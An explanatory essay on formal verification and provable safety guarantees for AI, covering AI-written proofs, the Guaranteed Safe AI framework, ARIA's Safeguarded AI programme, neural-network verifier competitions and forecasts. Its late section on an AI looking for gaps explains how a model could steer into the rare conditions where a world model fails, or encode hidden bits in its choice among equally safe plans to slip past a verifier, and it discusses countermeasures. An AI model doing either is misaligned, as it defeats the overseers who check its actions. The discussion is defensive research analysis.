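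This check can't catch a theorem that has consistent assumptions but is too weak, like the earlier one about the list-discarding program. Someone who knows what the program is for still has to read the theorem. For Signal, that meant about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules describing the processor, which is 0.4% of the length of the proofs but three times the length of the seL4 kernel. Leip points out that some of this work needs doing only once, because a good model of a processor can be reused for every program that runs on it.

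AI systems can also help write specifications, but how well they do it depends heavily on the task. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of programming problems that require a specification and a verified program in Lean. The table compares their result with two that Tolmach and Klaus cite.

| Task | What passed the automatic checks | What was right |
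|---|---|---|
| Specify a CLEVER programming problem in Lean | Not comparable | Arguably valid specifications for 98.8% |
| State graduate-level mathematics in Lean | 89.5% | 60.5% |
| Model a real system such as etcd | Nearly 100% | About 46% agreement with the actual code |

These results come from different AI systems and use different definitions of "right", so they can't show exactly how much harder one task is than another. But the pattern makes sense, because a short programming exercise such as sorting comes with a clear description of the answer, while a model of etcd has to capture years of decisions that exist only in the code. In the last two rows, the automatic checks also missed most of the errors. Using a second AI as a judge helps, but in another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

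### Is verification mainstream yet?

A year after Kleppmann's forecast, his claim about cost looks right, at least for human labour. Many of the proofs are now fully automated, though people still guide the specifications. His prediction that verification would become a normal part of software engineering has not yet come true.

There are some signs that software verification is becoming more common. In *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, Microsoft describes proofs about the cryptographic library that protects its operating systems and cloud services. Slides from Lean (2026) report more than 250,000 installations of its editor tools and list Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft among its industrial users. But many people use Lean for mathematics, and cryptography was one of the few fields that had already adopted verified software before language models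 could write proofs. The two largest projects of 2026 came from companies that develop the AI systems involved and had an interest in showing what those systems could do.

Ordinary programmers may start using formal methods for a different reason, to fix bugs. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a model to formalise one of the company's software tools and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. A programmer who wants bug fixes can check each one and ignore the theorems, so a faulty specification does little damage. Kleppmann's more ambitious idea, that people could stop reading AI-written code, would require them to trust the specification completely.

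## What is now forecast about guarantees for advanced AI?

The software proofs of 2026 concern what programs do inside a computer. Some researchers forecast that proofs will also keep advanced AI from doing harm in the outside world, even when the AI is more capable than any human. Few of these forecasts have dates, and most are conditional.

### "The only path"

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the boldest case in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that people could control artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses humans at most intellectual work) by building it to provably meet human requirements, and wrote that this would "soon be technically feasible".

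Their plan has three steps. First, AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge. It then turns them into proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Finally, a worldwide industry standard requires hardware to check the proofs and run only code that passes. A machine that makes DNA, for example, would make a design only with a proof that the result is safe. People would keep control of the specifications, and AI would help make sure nothing is missing from them. People would need to understand the specifications and a proof checker of a few hundred lines, but not the proofs.

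Tegmark and Omohundro claim that proof is the only path that *guarantees* control, which is close to true by definition if a guarantee means a proof. They also claim that their approach is "likely the only way to avoid existential risk", which is much stronger because other methods might keep AI safe without guaranteeing it.

The argument for the stronger claim starts from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which implies that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation those axioms allow. Computers have finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find and a malicious one will use. This argument shows at most that a proof of safety exists for any safe system, and that proof could still be far too long for anyone to find.

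They gave no date for "soon". They answered the objection that automating programming and verification would take decades by saying that most AI researchers had recently thought the same about what GPT-4 could do. That reply has held up well, since AI systems now write most code at some companies and find very long proofs by themselves. A later comment on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, apparently by Omohundro, reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The experts were right. The comment also predicted that this ability would "open the floodgates" to safety applications.

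### Three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a more general and more cautious proposal. It starts from the limits of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, its failure rate on similar roads is probably below one in a million miles. But that estimate may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. A guarantee should state such assumptions openly, and for this it needs three parts.

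The first is a world model, which describes what could happen after a given action in a given situation. It gives probabilities where they are known, but where they aren't, as with much human behaviour, it can list possibilities instead. The guarantee then has to hold for all of them.

The second part is a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The number might be the probability that the policy causes a blackout.

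The third part is a verifier, which calculates that number or proves a limit on it, and produces evidence that others can check. The AI system passes if the result is within a range that people have agreed to accept.

The division itself is old. Dalrymple and colleagues trace it to a problem-solving program that Newell and Simon published in 1961.

### A certificate for a power grid

David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, also directed a British research programme on the idea. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) suggested electricity grids as an early use. In a made-up example, much simpler than any real grid, an island town has a wind farm, a gas plant, a battery, and a backup generator that takes an hour to start. Each hour, a neural network sets how much electricity to draw from the battery in order to save gas.

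The world model makes these assumptions:

- The town never needs more than 60 megawatts, which the gas plant can supply alone.
- The wind farm may produce any amount from zero to its maximum, with no probabilities given.
- The gas plant fails in any given hour with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.
- If the plant fails, the backup fails to start with a probability of at most 1 in 100. Once running, it can supply the town for the rest of the day.

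The specification is that the probability of a blackout in the next 24 hours must be below 1 in 10,000.

The verifier first has to prove that, while the plant is working, the neural network never lets the battery fall below 60 megawatt-hours, enough to power the town for the hour that the backup needs. It can do this by induction, showing that if the battery holds at least 60 megawatt-hours at the start of an hour, the network's decision leaves at least 60 at the end, whatever the wind and demand. If the network has learned to drain the battery on windy evenings, this step fails. The verifier may then find a specific evening on which the network goes wrong, and developers can add that case to the training data.

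The rest is arithmetic. A blackout now requires the plant to fail in one of the 24 hours and the backup not to start, so its probability is at most:

24 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.000024

The final certificate would identify the exact network and world model, and state that if the battery holds at least 60 megawatt-hours at midnight, then for every pattern of wind and demand in the model, the probability of a blackout in the next 24 hours is at most 2.4 in 100,000. It would come with a proof that software could check.

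The certificate does not cover a heatwave that pushes demand to 65 megawatts. Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to allow for such errors in the model. If the model is wrong in any one step with a probability of at most *ε*, a guarantee that covers *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. Suppose the grid model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong in any given hour. Over 24 hours, the chance that it is wrong at some point is about 2.4 in 10,000, which is ten times the proved limit on blackouts and more than the specification allows. Even with a very good model, most of the remaining risk may come from the model rather than the proof.

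For this reason, the proposal also includes monitoring. If demand reaches 61 megawatts, software can detect that the model no longer applies and hand over to a simpler backup controller. In one design, the main controller may take each action only if the verifier first shows that the backup could very probably still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If that check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over immediately. Operators can also let a certificate expire after a day, so that the verifier only has to cover a short period.

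Dalrymple's own sample specification is subtler than the one above. It allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. A storm that cuts the town's cables would not count against the controller. But the result depends on what "nothing" means. If it means having no controller, and the grid would black out at once without one, everyone would be harmed anyway and even a terrible controller would meet the specification.

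### Stronger and weaker guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table gives examples, with their level numbers in brackets.

| Part | Weaker | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect (1) | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited (3) | No model needed, because the specification covers every possible world (5) |
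| Specification (0–7) | A rule in ordinary language that another AI interprets (2) | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties (3) | Everything people might want in every situation (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | Ordinary tests (1–3) or fuzzing (4–5) | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever (6–7) | A proved limit on the probability of failure (9), or a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

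They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8, where it can at least quantify how much it has left unchecked after a limited time. Their definition of "guaranteed safe" is broader and also allows estimates that are certain to become accurate only with unlimited computing time. Someone who hears that a system is "guaranteed safe" would therefore need to know its level on all three scales to judge the guarantee.

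The grid certificate would have a level 9 verifier, but its other two parts would only be at level 3. A household robot, one of the paper's more ambitious examples, would need a specification that no harm comes to people. The paper's appendix defines an event as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. The appendix calls this definition a starting point and says it would be very difficult to apply in a complex world model.

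The paper's forecasts are correspondingly modest. It describes its approach as promising and possibly necessary, and recommends it as one of several lines of research. It says narrow results may come quickly, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI chips that work only in permitted places. It gives no date for guarantees about advanced AI in general.

### Turning a neural network into ordinary code

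The verifier's hardest job in the grid example is to prove something about a neural network, which consists of a huge number of numerical settings that no programmer chose. Tegmark and Omohundro would rather replace the network with ordinary code before verification. They argue that neural networks are powerful because training can improve them through many tiny adjustments, whereas ordinary code can't change gradually. Once trained, however, a network is only one way of carrying out a computation, and ordinary code might do the same job just as well.

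They propose that a second AI, with full access to the trained network, work out the algorithm the network has learned and rewrite it as code with a proof. This would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. They prefer this to asking the first AI to explain itself, because an AI that could express all its knowledge as code might already be too powerful to control.

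They also suggest a way to measure progress. Researchers would use a known sorting program to produce pairs of unsorted and sorted lists, then train a network on them. They would then give an interpretability tool only the network and test whether it can recover a sorting program. For the island grid, such a tool might show that the network's behaviour amounts to a few rules about price, wind and battery charge, which would be much easier to verify.

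Dalrymple and colleagues think extraction could be easier in some fields than building a good world model, and harder in others. The rules of chess take a page to write down, but a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. A grid operator who cares about blackouts would still need a description of the grid, because the extracted code determines only what the controller does.

### ARIA's change of plan

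The largest practical test of these ideas was supposed to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. A government notice on Find a Tender described its aim as safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. Dalrymple originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", a set of AI systems that would help experts write world models and specifications, search for proofs, and train controllers that could meet the specifications. By the end, the programme was to show in at least one narrow field that an AI system with a guarantee could outperform existing operations. Full use in that field was to be worth billions of pounds.

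Dalrymple also hoped, more ambitiously, that the main developers would each have reason to use AI only behind gatekeepers as long as the others did. In his simplified model, they would if experts around the world came to agree that this approach could reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level in under 15 years, while delivering more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme just before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools that AI systems and people can use to write and check proofs.

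In 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications such as grids. The programme had assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, in which case gatekeepers could have been a safer way to offer its benefits. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had proved that assumption wrong. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. Ammann's new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. It puts cybersecurity first and leaves physical systems until the tools mature.

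These reasons don't suggest that the guarantees failed technically. ARIA gave up the grid demonstration before anyone had built it, partly because AI was improving faster than the programme had planned for. But ARIA has since moved to an easier target. Dalrymple's leading idea for a new demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power and water systems. A proof about a firewall concerns a program and its specification, like Anthropic's proofs about software libraries, whereas a proof about a grid controller would have needed a model of the grid.

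Results so far are preliminary. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects, some of them finished, that together are meant to define languages for world models, specifications and certificates. A team working on medicine supply has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses. ARIA has not reported a working controller with a safety certificate. In early December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacked the results. It had not yet announced the winners of an earlier call.

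### Which forecasts can be scored?

| Forecast | Deadline | Depends on | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will prove theorems at PhD level (experts cited in the comment apparently by Omohundro) | 2026 | Nothing further | Came true |
| This will open the floodgates to safety applications (same comment) | None | PhD-level theorem proving | Partly true for software security, not yet for AI acting in the world |
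| Provably safe general AI will soon be feasible (Tegmark and Omohundro) | "Soon" | Automated verification, and either extraction or AI that writes provable code | Too vague to score; the proof tools have advanced most |
| Only proof can avoid existential risk (same paper) | None | Nothing further | Cannot be scored yet |
| World models, specifications and verifiers can provide strong guarantees for advanced AI (Dalrymple and colleagues) | None | Progress on all three parts | Cannot be scored yet |
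| An AI system with a guarantee will beat existing operations in one narrow field (Dalrymple) | Late 2027 | ARIA's original funding plan | Not yet due, but ARIA has cancelled much of the plan |
| Developers will have reason to use only gatekeepers (same plan) | None | Expert agreement that gatekeepers can work within 15 years at a bearable cost | Condition not met, and now less likely |
| AI-assisted proofs will work on important real systems, starting with security (Ammann) | Late 2027 | Better tools and AI that stays reasonably reliable | Not yet due |

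The forecasts with dates concern theorem proving, security software and one narrow field. Nobody in the table has set a date for a guarantee about an AI system that is both highly capable and free to act in the world. Ammann's plan will be the easiest of the open forecasts to check, because the test is whether the attacking team breaks the software.

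## Which old obstacles apply to guarantees about AI systems?

Three of the obstacles to deductive synthesis were the difficulty of finding proofs, the lack of facts about each subject, and the difficulty of saying what a program should do. AI has since made it much easier to find proofs about ordinary software, but proofs about neural networks are still hard to find. The other two obstacles are larger than before, because a guarantee against harm has to describe the world as well as a program.

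### Landing airplanes

In 1989 McCarthy distinguished two kinds of program specification, by analogy with the distinction the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle had drawn between commanding someone to do something and getting them to do it. He called a specification *illocutionary* if it concerns only a program's inputs, outputs and internal records, and *perlocutionary* if it concerns the program's effects in the world.

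His example is a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. It can detect whether a pilot has asked to land, whether an airplane has landed and cleared the runway, whether one airplane is too close to the next, and whether a pilot has acknowledged an instruction. It can clear a pilot to land, or tell a pilot to slow down or follow a particular airplane.

One illocutionary requirement is that the program clears an airplane to land only after detecting that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program does this is a purely mathematical question about its text and programming language. The perlocutionary requirement is that the airplanes land safely. As McCarthy pointed out, this also depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots, sound airplanes, and every airplane using the system.

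Once someone writes these assumptions down, part of the perlocutionary requirement can be proved too, namely that no airplane lands while another is still on the runway. Because everyone uses the system and pilots obey it, a second airplane lands only after the program clears it. The program does that only after detecting that the first airplane has left, and because the sensors are accurate, the first airplane has in fact left.

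Only one step of this proof is about the program. If a pilot mishears an instruction, two airplanes may meet on the runway even though the program has no bug and the proof has no error. McCarthy thought any discussion of such programs that lacked a distinction of this kind was "doomed to confusion".

The distinction also applies to AI agents. If a hospital uses one to order medicines, an illocutionary requirement might be that the agent never sends an order above $10,000 without a pharmacist's approval. The perlocutionary requirement is that patients get their medicines, which depends on accurate stock records, reliable suppliers and pharmacists who read their messages.

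The agent also differs from McCarthy's program in one important way. People wrote the control-tower program, but the agent's decisions come from a neural network whose settings no programmer chose. A proof about the agent could therefore have any of four targets:

| Target | Example of a guarantee |
|---|---|
| Software around the model | No order above $10,000 goes out without a pharmacist's approval |
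| Hardware | The processor carries out that software's instructions correctly |
| The model's behaviour | If the stock figures change by less than 1%, the model still orders the same medicines |
| Outcomes in the world | The chance that any patient misses a dose this week because of a shortage is below 1 in 10,000 |

### Software and hardware around the model

The spending guarantee requires no knowledge of the neural network. A short program can hold every large order until a pharmacist approves it, whatever the network proposes. Researchers have proved the most about this kind of software, from the seL4 kernel proof to the AI-written proofs of 2026. Changing the software is also less of a problem than it was for the seL4 team, because an AI can redo much of the proof. The program that holds the orders can stay the same when the hospital switches to a newer model.

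It is still hard to say what the software should do. An agent that needs $12,000 worth of a drug could place two orders of $6,000 each, and the proof would remain valid. A weekly limit would cover this case, but somebody has to think of it, just as somebody had to think of jammed banknotes in Rich and Waters's cash machine.

Chip makers have also long used proofs for parts of their designs, such as arithmetic circuits, because mistakes in a finished chip are expensive to fix. But a proof about a design can't show that a particular chip follows it. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof, with no secret backdoors or manufacturing defects.

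Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* to answer Dickson and other critics. She suggested using cryptography to tie each proof to a specific system, and agreed that users would also need evidence that nobody had tampered with the hardware. That evidence has to come from inspections and tamper-resistant parts, so the old problem of the trusted base remains for physical devices.

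### Why neural networks are hard to verify

Most proofs about neural networks concern a property called local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Let *f* be a network that assigns a label to each input, and let *x* be a particular input, such as a picture stored as a list of numbers. The network is robust at *x* within distance *ε* if:

for every input *x*′ in which each number differs from the one in *x* by at most *ε*, *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*)

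A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If *ε* is one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, each number can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one. This gives about 3^3072 pictures, a number with 1,466 digits, so testing them all is impossible. The property also doesn't require the label to be right, so a network that labels a cat as a truck can still be robust.

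Proving robustness is hard because of the way networks compute. In many networks, each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). If we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But *n* units can be on or off in up to 2^*n* combinations, each with its own formula. For 300 units, that is up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

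Verifiers avoid most of these cases by calculating rough bounds first. For example, a network might have two units and one input *x* between −1 and 1. The first unit outputs *x* if *x* is positive and zero otherwise. The second outputs −*x* if *x* is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and we want to prove that the total never exceeds 1.

Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so the total is at most 2. That bound is too loose for the proof, so we split the problem by the sign of *x*. The second unit is off when *x* is at least 0, and the first is off when *x* is negative. The total is therefore at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof.

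In larger networks, the rough bounds often show that a unit is on for every permitted input, or off for every one, so the verifier doesn't have to split on it. If the bounds settle 290 of 300 units, at most 2^10, or 1,024, cases remain. However, probably no method is fast for every network. A logic puzzle can be turned into a network that violates its specification exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast would solve all such puzzles quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible.

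### What verifiers can prove

An annual competition tests the best verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams. A year later there were eleven, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

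| Network | Parameters (adjustable settings) | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Rules about which turn to advise | 139 proved, 47 false |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when selected pixels change | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every number changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 proved |
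| Filters for questions to chatbots | 4,000 | The label is the same throughout a region that contains rewordings of a sentence | 418 proved, 662 false |
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | The controller keeps a simulated drone stable | 68 proved, 12 false |

The search is now much faster on the aircraft networks. When researchers first studied these 186 problems, some took days and a few never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within about two minutes per problem. But the specifications are illocutionary, because they concern the network's advice and not whether aircraft collide.

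A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, use more complicated operations than simple on-off units. Those in the competition were deliberately small and labelled only about 60% of pictures correctly. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had removed the easiest ones, so the result of 123 out of 200 somewhat understates what the tool can do.

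Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition labelled 84% of its test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66% when each number in a picture changed by up to 2/255. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled only 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%.

These results are also less trustworthy than proofs in Lean. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the α,β-CROWN team had removed most pictures with counterexamples from that set, so it is a weak test for false proofs. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require proofs that other software can check. Many verifiers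 assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers.

AI is already helping to build the verifiers. Two researchers used Claude Code to write one called vibecheck in two months. It came second, solving 3,108 problems and giving no incorrect answers.

Researchers have also begun to combine proofs with interpretability. Earlier work on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, identified two attention heads that seemed to detect repeated names. An attention head determines how much the model draws on each word when processing another. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each head kept its main focus when the numbers representing a sentence changed slightly. For changes within a distance of 0.0005, the researchers could certify this on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other.

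This is useful because the two heads had looked alike to researchers who studied individual inputs. But it is far from guaranteeing what the model writes. Distances of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the smallest change that would replace one word or word fragment with another, and at 0.002 neither head passed. Results for deeper layers rely on an error estimate from samples, so they are not proofs. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample.

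In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing library, argued that the weights of AI models are "completely intractable to reason about". He said that even a very small model, with a few billion parameters, was far too large for verification tools, and that proofs that ignored rounding would be irrelevant. The 2026 competition results mostly support this, since the largest network was less than a tenth of that size. The point about rounding is a little too strong, because one tool, PyRAT, can account for rounding on ordinary processors.

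Advocates of guaranteed safety reply that nobody has to verify the weights. In the approach Ammann defends, a verifier checks the AI's proposed actions against a world model and a specification before they take effect. This avoids the 2^*n* cases because the verifier has to check only one action or plan at a time. But the guarantee then depends entirely on whether the world model and specification are good enough.

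### Models of the world

Dickson argued that guarantees about AI systems won't be good enough for the most serious threats. His example was the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to the surface of Mars. Engineers had proved that its onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had not proved that the lander would land safely or that its electronics would keep working. McCarthy had made the same distinction. Dickson expected that any guarantee about the physical world would be about a simplified model of it and would hold only for short periods.

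Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about models, but she argues that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it is conservative. For example, a model may specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Similarly, the certificate for the island grid relied only on the assumption that demand would never exceed 60 megawatts.

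Conservative models also help with Dickson's complaint about missing data. He thought a guarantee would need detailed and complete measurements of the starting conditions. The grid certificate needs only one measurement, confirming that the battery holds at least 60 megawatt-hours at midnight. In exchange, the operators have to keep more energy in reserve than they will usually need.

Dickson also said that advocates mostly wanted proofs of zero failures, and that rough estimates would be a much more reasonable goal. Ammann calls this a false choice, since a proof can also establish that the chance of a failure is at most 1%. She thinks short-term guarantees can be valuable too, if a simpler backup system can take over when they expire. Dickson's criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro's boldest claims better than it fits the plan by Dalrymple and colleagues, which allows for probabilities throughout.

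The two sides disagree more sharply about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA should require proof that each sequence is safe. Dickson argued that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating an entire human body. Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Ammann replied with a conservative rule. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so a verifier could check each protein that the sequence encodes against each protein on the surface of human cells, and pass the sequence only if no pair would let the virus in. The rule would reject some useful gene therapies. It would also miss some dangers, such as sequences that code for toxins, which can do harm without any virus entering a cell. Ammann acknowledged that her broader plan for biological defence was too hard for current technology.

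A simpler rule is that the machine makes only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. This is an illocutionary specification, so a proof of it would concern only the machine and its software. But the board would still have to answer the biological question of which sequences are safe.

Hatfield-Dodds made this point about guaranteed safety in general. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly which threats matter and why. Ammann answers that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit.

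Both are partly right. Moving the problem helps when the new version is easier to check. For example, a meter can show whether demand for electricity has passed 60 megawatts. It helps less when the new version is a list of the ways DNA can harm people, because no instrument can show that the list is complete.

For this reason, Ammann limits her claims to fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do. The hospital's agent falls in between. A model could put reasonable limits on total demand for a drug, but probably not on the chance that a tired pharmacist will read a warning.

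Researchers' proofs about outcomes so far fit these limits. The drone in the competition moves in only two dimensions, and a neural network approximates the physics of its motion. Another set of problems concerns networks that predict how to run a power system without overloading its lines or breaking other limits. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of 69 properties and found counterexamples to six, but the people who proposed the problems acknowledge that the changes in demand they consider don't exactly match physical laws. These guarantees are about mathematical models, and the competition did not test how well the models match real drones or grids.

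### Can AI build the models?

Experts had to write every domain theory for KIDS and Amphion by hand. Ammann expects AI to speed this up by drafting parts of a model, suggesting corrections, and finding surprising consequences that reveal mistakes. People would still write and review the models with its help, because an AI that builds a model alone might introduce errors, perhaps deliberately. Dickson thought AI would help with proofs but much less with models and specifications. He argued that if only a superintelligent AI could build adequate models, the help would come too late.

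Both were right about proofs. When Ammann wrote, the best success rate on one test of automated theorem proving had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI systems have since written millions of lines of proof about real software. The evidence is less encouraging for AI-written models of real systems. Models of software such as the database etcd often failed to match the actual code, but researchers could measure the mismatch by comparing the two. To check a model of a hospital's supply chain, they would have to collect data from the hospital and its suppliers, which takes time however capable the AI is.

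Hatfield-Dodds also objected to using AI to write verified software instead of building generally capable AI. He liked verified software, but doubted it could compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He thought restricting AI to the role of a tool would be unstable, because a user could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out that action automatically.

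Ammann replies that many narrow uses could add up to broad protection. Verified software for power, water and transport systems would limit the damage that any hostile person or AI could do, even if nobody had verified the AI. She doesn't present guaranteed safety as a complete solution, and Hatfield-Dodds also favours a mix of methods. They disagree mainly about how much of the danger the narrow uses would remove.

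### When the AI looks for gaps

Older verification projects rarely had to consider whether the system under study might be working against them, as a capable AI might. In the grid example, the model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong in any given hour. That figure makes sense if errors in the model turn up by chance. If an AI can find the rare conditions in which the model is wrong and bring them about, the chance of an error may be close to 1. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula would still be valid, but only with an error rate that holds for the actions this AI would choose.

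An AI could also hide messages in its answers. Suppose it plans 50 deliveries, each with two equally safe routes. There are 2^50 acceptable plans, so the choice among them can carry 50 bits of information, enough for a six-letter word at eight bits per letter. A verifier that checks only safety would accept all of them.

Ammann proposes that the AI should also have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then convey at most one bit, by giving the answer or declining to. For the deliveries, the specification might require the cheapest safe plan, with a fixed rule for ties. But the AI would have to prove that no other safe plan is cheaper, which is usually much harder than proving that one plan is safe. If this is too difficult, Ammann suggests limiting the number of bits instead, though a short message might still get through.

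## How much should the record of failed forecasts count?

Researchers spent decades promising automatic programming and routine program verification, and most of the promises failed or came true very late. Someone who knows nothing about world models or neural networks could argue from this record that forecasts of provably safe AI will probably fail too. The strength of that argument depends on which old forecasts we compare the new ones with, and on why the old ones failed.

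### Choosing what to compare

Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a reference class, and reasoning from such a set the outside view. For example, what the neighbours paid for their last ten kitchens may predict the cost of a new kitchen better than the builder's plan does. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) cites evidence that the outside view improves forecasts in at least some fields. It adds that people rarely justify their choice of cases beyond a general similarity.

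At least three reference classes look reasonable for provable guarantees about AI:

| Reference class | Early forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic programming | Balzer, 1973: users will describe tasks in ordinary language | Largely came true about fifty years later, without proofs |
| Program verification | McCarthy, from 1960: proofs will replace debugging | First full proof of a practical kernel's code in 2009, still not routine in 2026 |
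| AI mathematics | Newell and Simon, 1957: a computer will prove an important new theorem within ten years | Decades late, then very fast progress in 2025 and 2026 |

Someone who picks verification as the precedent will expect proofs about a few important systems long before such proofs become normal, while someone who picks mathematics will treat a long wait as weak evidence about how fast progress will be once a method works. But mathematicians usually have the statement they want to prove before they start. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, whereas nobody has adequately defined harm for a household robot.

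Automatic programming also suggests that a forecast about a method can fail because people get the result another way. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied AI timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy, thought it was probably easier to forecast what a technology will do than how it will do it, because economic incentives favour the result over the method. Companies wanted working programs, and they accepted them from language models without asking for proofs. Forecasts of "provably safe AI" are also about a method. If most buyers are satisfied with AI that testing and monitoring have made fairly safe, these forecasts could fail even if proofs would have worked.

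### A calculation with waiting times

A simple rule turns a long wait into a probability. What follows is an illustration and not a serious estimate. Suppose people have tried to do something for *T* years without success. If we know nothing else, we might assume that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the whole wait, from the first attempt to the eventual success. The wait will end within the next *t* years if we are already at least *T*/(*T* + *t*) of the way through it. The chance of that is:

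1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*) = *t*/(*T* + *t*)

After fifty years of failure, the chance of success in the next fifty is therefore one half.

Green derived small programs with a theorem prover in 1969. Fifty years later, no system could write ordinary software from a description. Given that record, the rule puts the chance of success between 2019 and 2026 at 7/57, or about 12%. Language models automated much of programming in that period. This doesn't refute the rule, since an event with a 12% chance should happen about one time in eight. But the rule depends only on elapsed time, so it would have given the same 12% if nobody had been working on language models.

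The result also depends heavily on when we start counting. Here is the chance the rule gives for a provable guarantee about advanced AI in the seven years after 2026:

| Start of the wait | *T* | Chance within 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1960, when McCarthy by his own account first proposed replacing debugging with proofs | 66 | 10% |
| 1989, when McCarthy explained what a proof about a program's effects on the world would need | 37 | 16% |
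| 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro proposed provably safe general AI | 3 | 70% |

All three dates are defensible, so the rule can't tell us much until someone gives a good reason to prefer one of them.

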